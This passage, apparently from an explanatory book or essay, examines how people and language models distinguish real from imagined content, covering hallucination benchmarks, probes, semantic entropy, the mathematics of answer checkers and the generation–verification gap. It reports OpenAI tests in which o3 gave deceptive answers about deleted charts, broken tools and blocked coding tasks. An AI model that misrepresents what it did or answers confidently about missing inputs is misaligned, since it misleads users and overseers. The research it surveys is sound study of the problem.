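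Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, compared three explanations of how people normally avoid such confusion. Imagination and sight might be separate signals that never mix. The brain might also recognise what it intended to imagine and discount it, as Perky's result suggests. Or the two signals might add up to one, which the brain judges by its strength:

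total signal = imagined signal + signal from the eyes

A person would then judge the content to be real whenever the total crosses a threshold.

Participants imagined stripes of a given tilt while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, real stripes faded in until they were barely detectable. These were tilted either the same way as the imagined stripes or at right angles to them. Participants then said whether they had seen something real. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that real stripes may appear start looking for them.

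The three explanations predict different results. If the signals are separate, it should not matter what people imagine. If the brain discounts what it meant to imagine, matching stripes should seem less real. If the signals add up, matching stripes should seem more real, and they did. When the tilts matched, 41% of participants called the stripes real, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. Participants who called the matching stripes real also rated their own imagery as more vivid. They might have been rating the clarity of the real stripes by mistake, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed them no stripes. Those who wrongly believed they had seen some again reported more vivid imagery.

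According to this account, nothing in an imagined experience itself marks it as made up. People judge whether an experience is real by its strength, which usually works because imagined pictures are fainter than seen ones. This fails when the imagined signal is strong or the real one is weak. People use similar shortcuts to judge memories. Gershman notes that memories of real events tend to hold more sensory detail, and fewer traces of the thinking behind them, than memories of imagined ones, and that people use both cues. The invented 27% in the summary of the poetry paper would seem real by these cues, since it is exact and carries no trace of how it arose.

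People who mistake an imagined pattern for a real one might still feel less sure of it. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports two experiments, with 102 and 111 people, in which participants looked for faint stripes over many trials while imagining the same stripes, different stripes or nothing. Imagining the same stripes made them readier to report stripes. Their response bias, c, fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, while d′, which measures how well they could detect the stripes, did not change significantly.

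Dijkstra and colleagues found that when people imagined the same stripes they were looking for, they needed less evidence both to say yes and to feel sure. People with insight into this effect would have been less confident when they reported stripes they were also imagining. A direct comparison of confidence ratings was inconclusive in the first experiment. In the second, people were *more* confident in their reports of stripes when they imagined the same ones. The main conclusion comes from a statistical model that the researchers tested against simulated people with either full insight or none. The data rule out full insight but are consistent with a little insight.

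After the experiments, many participants realised that their imagination had affected them. In the first experiment, 24 of the 51 people who answered the question thought so. In the second, participants rated the effect at 68 on average, on a scale where 50 meant no influence and higher numbers meant more reports of stripes. However, their beliefs about the size of the effect were not significantly related to the size of the effect they showed. They knew that imagination can mislead but could not tell on which trials it had. A notice under a chatbot's window that the model may make mistakes has the same shortcoming, because it applies equally to every answer.

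### Asking a model about a picture that isn't there

A question about a picture that nobody attached is the closest thing to a visible gap for a language model, because the model can detect from the prompt alone that the picture is missing. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

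The result for o3 shows that an obvious gap can have almost no effect on a model's answers. GPT-5 improved at least partly because of its training, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some of these tasks, OpenAI had removed an important part of the user's request. Its example is a question about an unavailable image. The test resembles this training, so it shows that a model can learn to report this kind of gap but is weaker evidence about other kinds.

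The table shows OpenAI's other results from August 2025, as the share of cases in which each model gave an answer it should not have. For the first three tests, this is the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned.

| Test | What is missing | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about deleted charts | The image | 87% | 9% |
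| Web research with broken tools | The search results | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | For example, network access | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable or unclear questions (AbstentionBench) | A question with a proper answer | 56% | 47% |
| Short factual questions without web access (SimpleQA) | Often, the fact itself | 46% | 40% |

The improvements are large in tests where the prompt or an error message reveals the gap, and small where the gap is in the question's premises or the model's memory. This fits the hypothesis from the studies of vision and hearing. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on broken tools, missing inputs and blocked coding tasks, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from that training and how much from the gap being visible.

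The SimpleQA results also show how often the models declined to answer. The reasoning version of GPT-5 was right on 55% of the questions and wrong on 40%, so it gave no answer on about 5%. o3 was right on 54% and wrong on 46%, so it almost always answered. The smaller models differed more. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. Its successor, the small reasoning version of GPT-5, was right on 22%, wrong on only 26%, and declined to answer the other half.

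The successor got almost as many questions right, which suggests it declined selectively. A model that declined half the questions at random would have lost about half its right answers too. If both small models had the same facts available, the newer one answered 22 of the 24 questions it would have got right and 26 of the 75 it would have got wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. This is a rough estimate, and the true value could be well above or below it because the models are different. Still, the figures suggest that the newer model has some usable information about which answers are guesses. That information is far from complete, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

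### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Anthropic looked for such a trace inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each become active for something recognisable, such as a particular person. They then traced which features strengthen or weaken which others.

The researchers found that the model refuses by default, because features that lead towards "I can't answer that" are active as soon as a user asks a question. Features that represent a familiar name or a known answer suppress them, and the model then answers. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin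 question, the model said that he plays chess.

The circuit can also misfire without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper by other people. According to Anthropic, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper he had written.

Familiarity with a name and knowledge of a fact about its bearer usually go together, just as vividness and reality do. A check that relies on familiarity therefore works for unknown people and very famous ones, and is most likely to fail for people who are only somewhat known. The evidence that the features affect the answer is unusually good, because when researchers changed the features, the answer changed too. But it comes from a few examples in one model, and Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying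 explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### Asking the model, or reading its activations

If a model holds some trace of guessing, the simplest way to find it is to ask the model. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model a question with one of the model's own answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. They measured the probability the model gave to the word for "true" rather than using its reply. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported that large models were fairly well calibrated when the question had the right format. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right.

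Calibration differs from discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns each a 60% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't help identify the wrong ones. Calibration can also worsen with later training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before the company trained it to behave as an assistant, and matched much less closely afterwards. Declining to answer is a cruder kind of self-report, and the SimpleQA results show how much it varied between models released in the same year.

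A probe bypasses what the model says about itself. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions whose answers they know and record the numbers inside the network, its activations, as it answers. They label each answer right or wrong and fit a simple formula that separates the two groups:

estimated chance of a wrong answer = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of recorded activations, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then apply the formula to questions they held back.

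In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly on average, depending on the model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They used web searches to label the training examples. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the probes gave a randomly chosen invented item a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one 90% of the time. Semantic entropy scored 71% on the same test and needs many more runs of the model.

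Probes require access to the network's activations, which outside users of commercial models do not have. A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies wrong answers in its training examples, such as an unfamiliar name, and then fail on a different kind of question. And if a model learned a false claim from its training text the same way it learned the true ones, its activations for the two may not differ in a way the probe can detect.

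### What repeated answers can reveal

Sampling needs neither activations nor labelled training examples. Semantic entropy, the measure from Farquhar and colleagues, uses the scatter of repeated answers as the trace of a guess. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a little-known painter was born, and five answers name Leeds, three name Bradford and two name York, each in different words. Sorted by meaning, they form groups of five, three and two:

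H = −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49

With a threshold of 1, the system declines to answer. Without sorting by meaning, ten differently worded answers would count as ten different answers, and the entropy would be about 3.3 even if they all named Leeds.

For longer texts such as biographies, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into single claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question several times. If a biography says that the painter was born in Leeds and the new answers name three different towns, the system flags the claim. An earlier method, SelfCheckGPT from 2023, generates the whole passage several more times and checks whether each sentence of the original agrees with the new versions.

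People seem to use a similar cue. In the tone experiments, Baykan and colleagues compared whether listeners' confidence depended more on how often they were right about a kind of tone or on how consistently they gave the same answer to it. A statistical model with consistency explained 50% of the variation in confidence, while one with accuracy explained 24%. This also explains why listeners trusted their wrong answers about the interrupted tone. They heard it as unbroken nearly every time, so their wrong answers were consistent.

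Semantic entropy likewise detects unstable guesses but misses errors that the model repeats, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups and not on which group is right. A model that names the correct town in 95% of runs and a wrong one in 5% scores about 0.29, and so does a model with those percentages reversed. A threshold of 1 would flag neither.

The more often a model repeats an error, the less likely ten runs are to show any disagreement. If it gives the same wrong answer in half of all runs, the chance that all ten agree on it is about one in a thousand. If it does so in 95% of runs, the chance is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. More runs measure more precisely how much the answers vary, but they don't make the model repeat the error less often. Asking a different model can expose some repeated errors, unless that model learned the same mistake.

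## How much a checker of given accuracy improves the output

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A checker then accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 630 right answers and 60 wrong ones get through. Of the 690 answers that reach the user, 91% are right. If p is the generator's accuracy, a the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate, then

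share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps p at 0.7 and a at 0.9 and varies only f.

| f | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | No answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 630 | 213 | 157 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 630 | 60 | 310 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 630 | 15 | 355 | 98% |

The most lenient checker removes fewer than a third of the wrong answers, and researchers have measured a false acceptance rate of 71% in practice.

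The formula is Bayes' rule again, and it is simpler in odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = p/(1 − p) × a/f

With f at 0.20, the check raises the odds that an answer is right from 7:3 to 10.5:1. The checker affects accuracy only through the ratio a/f. A stricter checker with a = 0.45 and f = 0.10 has the same ratio, 4.5, and its accepted answers are also 91% right. But it accepts 345 answers instead of 690, and rejects 385 right ones instead of 70. A checker that accepts at random has a ratio of 1, so it reduces the number of answers without improving their accuracy.

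The result also depends heavily on the generator. If the model gets only 5% of a harder set of questions right, 19% of the answers that pass the checker with a ratio of 4.5 are right. Someone who tested this checker on easy questions would badly overestimate how well it performs on hard ones.

A check on a single answer can't increase the number of right answers, because pa is never larger than p. The loss can be large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Iyengar reports that an AI agent fixed 32.5% of faults in real software in one attempt, but only 25.1% when a language model filtered its repairs and it had no second attempt. The filter rejected some repairs that worked.

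### When more checks don't help

One way to lower f is to check each answer three times and accept it only if it passes every time. If the checks err independently, a wrong answer passes all three with probability f³ and a right one with probability a³. With f = 0.46 and a = 0.9, 82% of accepted answers are right with one check and about 95% with three.

Now suppose that 40% of wrong answers always pass, perhaps because the checker makes the same mistake, and that the rest pass each check 10% of the time. One check gives f = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. Three checks only reduce f to 0.4006, while the share of right answers that pass falls to 73%. The accepted answers are then about 81% right, slightly worse than after one check. After ten checks they are 67% right, which is worse than with no check at all, because each check discards a tenth of the remaining right answers but none of the wrong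 answers that always pass.

If the checker instead rejects the same right answers every time, a stays at 0.9 and further checks do no harm, but accuracy still can't rise above 84%.

A majority vote is less strict than requiring every check to pass, but it doesn't solve the problem. Iyengar shows that extra votes improve the accepted answers only if they raise the ratio a/f, and tests this with eight language models judging answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one vote to nine raised a from 0.93 to 0.96 and f from 0.51 to 0.53. The ratio fell slightly, and the number of problems solved barely changed, because many of the wrong answers got a majority of the votes. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes cut f by a quarter and raised a by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, the extra votes added 4.8 percentage points.

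A designer therefore can't tell from a single check's error rates whether repeating it will help. Iyengar proposes measuring the generator and checker on a small set of questions with known answers, then using the results to choose how many candidates to generate and how many checks to run. Across the settings in the study, versions of this method came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as "always use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

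### Retrying until an answer passes

Many systems respond to a rejection by having the generator try again. On a question the model never gets right, every try is another chance for a falsehood to pass:

chance of accepting a falsehood within n tries = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.20, ten tries give an 89% chance that at least one candidate passes, and with f = 0.05 the chance is still 40%. This assumes that each try produces a new candidate with an independent chance of passing. If the model repeats the same wrong answer and the checker always gives it the same verdict, retrying doesn't change the result.

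Retrying wouldn't lower accuracy if all questions were equally hard. Iyengar gives an exact formula for that case, where s = pa + (1 − p)f is the chance that a candidate passes:

chance of a right, accepted answer within n tries = (pa/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes. For the checker with f = 0.20, the result rises from 63% after one try to 89% after three and levels off at 91%, because more tries raise the second factor but not the first.

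But questions differ in difficulty. At the opposite extreme, the model's 70% accuracy comes from 700 questions it always gets right and 300 it never gets right.

| Tries allowed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | No answer | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 60 | 310 | 91% |
| 2 | 693 | 108 | 199 | 87% |
| 5 | 700 | 202 | 98 | 78% |
| 10 | 700 | 268 | 32 | 72% |

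Allowing ten tries per question cancels nearly all of the checker's benefit. Answers to easy questions pass early, so later tries go almost entirely to questions the model can't answer. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 57% on the second try to 14% on the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical problems. When human experts re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check, they found more false ones among the problems that had needed more attempts. A system should therefore record how many tries each accepted answer took.

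Real models fall between the two extremes. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, solves an average of 27% of a set of 128 mathematics problems in a single try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer to 96% of them. Iyengar reports that the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming tasks. They generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and used its original tests as the checker. They then ran a much larger set of tests to find out which of the accepted programs worked. A system earned one point for a working program, lost a fixed number of points for an accepted faulty one, and scored zero if no program passed the original tests.

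If a wrong answer lost four points, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. In the 1,000 questions above, for instance, the second try adds 63 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so it improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.3 times the value of a right one. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why false acceptances rose steeply with more tries for some models and only gradually for others.

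They also conclude that a weak model often can't match a strong one by retrying. If the weak model's accepted programs are right less often than the strong model's first attempts, no number of tries will make it as accurate.

Iyengar's results seem to contradict this because the two papers measure different things. In Iyengar, the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of tasks right, the strong one gets 90% right, and every right program passes. By the formula, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are then right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model's percentage is higher because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch.

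A checker that gives scores can partly adjust for this. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed. The scoring models had generally given the larger model's answers higher scores, which is a shift in response bias, not a loss of discriminability.

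Picking the highest-scoring candidate can still fail on hard questions. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows mathematically that when good answers are rare, drawing more candidates raises the chance of selecting a bad answer that the checker accepts.

Another try can fix a false rejection only if the checker accepts some right answers to that task. Stroebl and colleagues mention that a checker might reject every right answer to a task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It does happen when language models write the checking programs. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong, and more tries can't help with those tasks. An average a of 0.7 might therefore mean that each right answer has a 70% chance of being accepted, or that the checker accepts every right answer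 on 70% of tasks and none on the other 30%.

### A lower limit on the generator's errors

So far, we have taken the generator's accuracy as given. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this accuracy has a limit, which they derive from a kind of checking. Their result matters most for a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to be an assistant.

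The proof starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. It assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues then construct a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items come from the distribution of the training data, and the other half are errors drawn from E with equal probability. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. A simple rule classifies an item as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem says that

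err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are:

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the rule misclassifies.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures calibration at one point. It is the difference between how often the model generates texts above the 1/|E| threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

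A second version, which covers questions, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. The threshold also uses this smallest number.

The factor of two comes from the test's even split between valid texts and errors. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the rule classifies an error as valid, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. The rule can also misclassify valid texts as errors when the model gives them a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the low-probability texts it generates must be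 errors.

The theorem's limit can be close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose the model has no information about some people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as an error, including the true one. It gets half the test wrong, so err_iiv is 0.5. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

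A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The training distribution in this example always gives a date, so δ is 1 and the limit drops below zero. The theorem therefore allows a model without errors, as long as it is badly calibrated to its training data.

This explains an apparent disagreement about whether models must hallucinate. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026) that hallucinations are inevitable because models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". He is describing a calibrated model that has to guess. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *why language models hallucinate*, lists inevitability as a misconception because models can abstain.

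Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts from the theorem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Rarity does not fully explain confabulation, because invented references have been a prominent problem even though books and articles tend to appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

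### What the theorem says about checking

The theorem only partly supports the idea that a model can clean up its own answers because judging is easier than generating. It shows that a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must do well on the Is-It-Valid test when wrong texts far outnumber valid ones. But it sets no upper limit on generated errors, so a model that does well on the test may still generate many.

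The test also differs from a real checker's task because its errors are random, whereas a checker in a generate-then-verify system receives errors made by the system's own generator, which tend to be the more probable ones. So err_iiv can't be used as f. The rule also uses only the generator's probabilities, while a real checker may have a document or a program to use.

The limit also does not apply to what is left after a check. A system that used the same rule to check the unknown birthdays would reject every date, so it would make no errors but would also answer none of the questions.

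### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a wild guess can only help the score. Only one of the ten widely used tests they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q)L on average. This beats abstaining when

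q > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes it worth answering only above 50% confidence. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its more cautious successor, but with a penalty of 1 it scores −51 per 100 questions and the successor scores −4, both below the 0 they would have scored by answering nothing.

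The same reasoning shows when a checker is worth having. If the generator answers every question and the system abstains after a rejection, the check pays when

L > p(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of right answers lost, and the denominator is the share of wrong answers removed. With p = 0.7 and a = 0.9, a checker with f = 0.20 raises the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 points, while one with f = 0.71 does so only if the penalty is more than 0.8.

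*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, tests such a check on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains. The table shows the shares of all questions, derived from the published scores, and approximate values of a and f.

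| Model | Right / wrong without the check | Right / wrong with the check | a | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but only a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. That model was already leaving about a third of the questions unanswered, so its remaining errors may have been ones it repeats, though this is a guess. The experiment was not a controlled comparison between models.

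The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 0.05 points per question to 0.28.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the test question, which they call an open rubric. Telling GPT-5 about a penalty of 1 raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. When the instructions set no penalty for errors, the system chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy no longer fell. But stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check.

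Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident an answer should be, so a model that abstains well under an open rubric may still guess in ordinary use. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful check, but because it tests finished models, it can't show how much of their guessing came from training towards such scores.

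## When a model can recognise a truth it cannot produce

When a language model checks its own answer without documents or tools, the same network produces both the answer and the verdict. Such a check can remove an answer that the model happened to sample despite giving it a low probability. To do more, the check has to draw on something the model did not use to produce the answer.

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A computational gap arises when a solution is easier to check than to find, and a factual gap when a fact is easier to recognise than to recall. An aesthetic gap arises when a model prefers better writing than it can produce, though there is no right answer to measure that preference against.

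### Puzzles are easier to check than to solve

In a 4 × 4 Sudoku, every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a full grid takes twelve quick checks, one for each row, column and block, while filling one in may take a lot of trial and error. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can serve as a generator if it tests one candidate after another, so checking has an advantage because it avoids that search. No one yet knows whether such searches can always be avoided, which is the P versus NP question.

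In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models without assistant training try to solve 288 of these Sudoku puzzles, judge their own solutions and keep the ones they rated well. For the largest Qwen 2 model, with 72 billion parameters, 9% of all solutions were right, compared with 26% of those it kept. The three smaller versions gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that the smaller models' training data probably included people checking mathematics but not Sudokus.

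A model can't check a bare fact from the answer alone, the way it can check a completed Sudoku grid. Suppose someone asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the model correctly proposes Oasis. To judge that answer, the model needs the same memory of the gig that it needed to produce it. Reasoning could rule out a band that formed after the club closed, but only if the model remembers those dates, and this check would not rule out a wrong band from the right years.

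### Facts are easier to recognise than to recall

People and models can recall a fact from one prompt but not from another. People who can't think of a name often recognise it in a list, and Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found something similar in language models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably recall 26% to 34% of them when asked without that text.

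Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia sentence ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") but 74% when the question reversed it ("Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). In multiple-choice versions, the reversed questions were no harder for any model, so the models had stored the connection but could not always use it to produce the name.

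The candidate therefore seems to help with judging by giving the memory another cue. A cue can also mislead. In Samuel's experiment, listeners who had just heard the intact word were worse at noticing that one of its sounds was missing. Multiple-choice tests also overstate how well a model recognises the truth, because it can eliminate options it knows to be wrong.

### Teaching models facts that do not exist

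Nobody outside the companies that train commercial models knows how often a given fact appeared in the training data. So Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts on subjects such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten sentences about each fact and used them to train open models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). From each family, they trained one model with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

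The training data contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models what cures the disease and, separately, whether Hoibalbali does. They asked the second question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to say yes would not improve a model's results.

Models in all four families, at both sizes, learned to verify facts before they learned to produce them. For a while, they verified facts well above chance but produced almost none of them. Further training usually closed this gap, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts its training text, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

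The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated real facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off well above their ability to produce them. Verification stayed more accurate in larger models and in those that had spent longer learning the invented facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers gave each fact a new answer and trained the models only on the updated sentences. The models soon stopped producing the old answer, but they still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and note that none of the training sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong.

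This result suggests that the models verify partly by familiarity, accepting a pair of names because the two appeared together in training. The other test statements can't rule this out because the false ones paired an invented name with a real one. A model could reject the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria, for example, because the pair was new. The outdated answer was a harder test because its pair was false but familiar, and the models failed it.

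### How to measure the gap

Davidson and colleagues score generation, U_G, as the average probability that the model gives the right answer. If α is the share of statements put to the model that are false, their score for verification is

U_V = (1 − α) × a + α × (1 − f)

where a and f are again the true and false acceptance rates. A model that always gives the more common verdict scores max(α, 1 − α) without knowing anything, so they subtract that:

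U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

With equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that accepts everything has a U_V of 0.5 and a corrected score of zero.

For a model that checks its own answers, α is its error rate, 1 − U_G. Davidson and colleagues define the gap in this case as

Δ = U_SV − U_G

where U_SV is the accuracy of the model's verdicts on its own answers. A large Δ need not mean a useful check. A model that answers 5% of questions correctly and rejects every answer it gives has a U_SV of 0.95 and a Δ of 0.90, but no answer ever gets through.

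Song and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the check improves the answers that remain. For one question and a yes-or-no check, with p as the share of right answers, their gap is

gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f) − p

They also report the gap as a share of the possible improvement, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

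Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave like the ones they had trained by asking GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about events between 2002 and 2024. The questions covered closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many outlets report; NBA basketball scores, which fewer report; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which people soon forget. To make the false statements, the researchers changed the index value by up to 2%, the scores by one to ten points, or two of the five lottery numbers.

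For the oldest events, models could often neither produce nor verify the answer. For later events they could verify it but not produce it, and for recent events they could usually do both. The change came earliest for share prices, later for basketball, and was never complete for the lottery.

GPT 5.4 gave the right score for half of the games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about such a game, Alice is right, and they ask the model about each score separately. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), and does the reverse 2.4% of the time. It accepts both scores about 10% of the time and rejects both about 18% of the time.

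Bob's score was altered at random, though. GPT 5.4 might accept more than 12% of its own wrong answers, because they are likely to seem more plausible to it.

The averages over all three subjects are less impressive than they look. GPT 5.4 answered 45% of the questions correctly and gave the right verdict on 73% of the statements, which Davidson and colleagues report as a gap of 28 points without correcting for lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and tosses a coin for the rest, then

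share of right verdicts = k + (1 − k)/2

For GPT 5.4, k is 46% and the score on open questions is 45%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 66% and 65%. Guessing could therefore explain nearly all of the average gap. It doesn't explain the results for the 2013 games, where k is 68% but the score on open questions is 50%, or for the invented facts, which models verified well above chance but almost never produced. Recognition has an advantage, but mainly for facts that a model has only partly learned.

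More reasoning did not improve recall here. Raising GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning setting from low to medium increased the share of true statements it accepted from 71% to 91%, but also increased the share of false ones it accepted from 46% to 57%. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that their reasoning models could not recall directly. But they compared reasoning with no reasoning, and they asked about names and places as well as numbers.

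The smallest model, GPT 5.4 nano, declined to answer most questions about less widely reported events, but every model, including nano, always gave a verdict when asked to judge a claim. A model like this, used as a checker, will judge claims it knows nothing about.

Models showed a weaker form of the multi-verse state on song charts, which change every week. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

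### One fact at three stages of learning

Suppose a model is learning that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari. At each stage, someone asks it for the cure 1,000 times, and the same model checks every answer. The rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the model can do | Right answers | a | f | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
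| Neither produce nor recognise the cure | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
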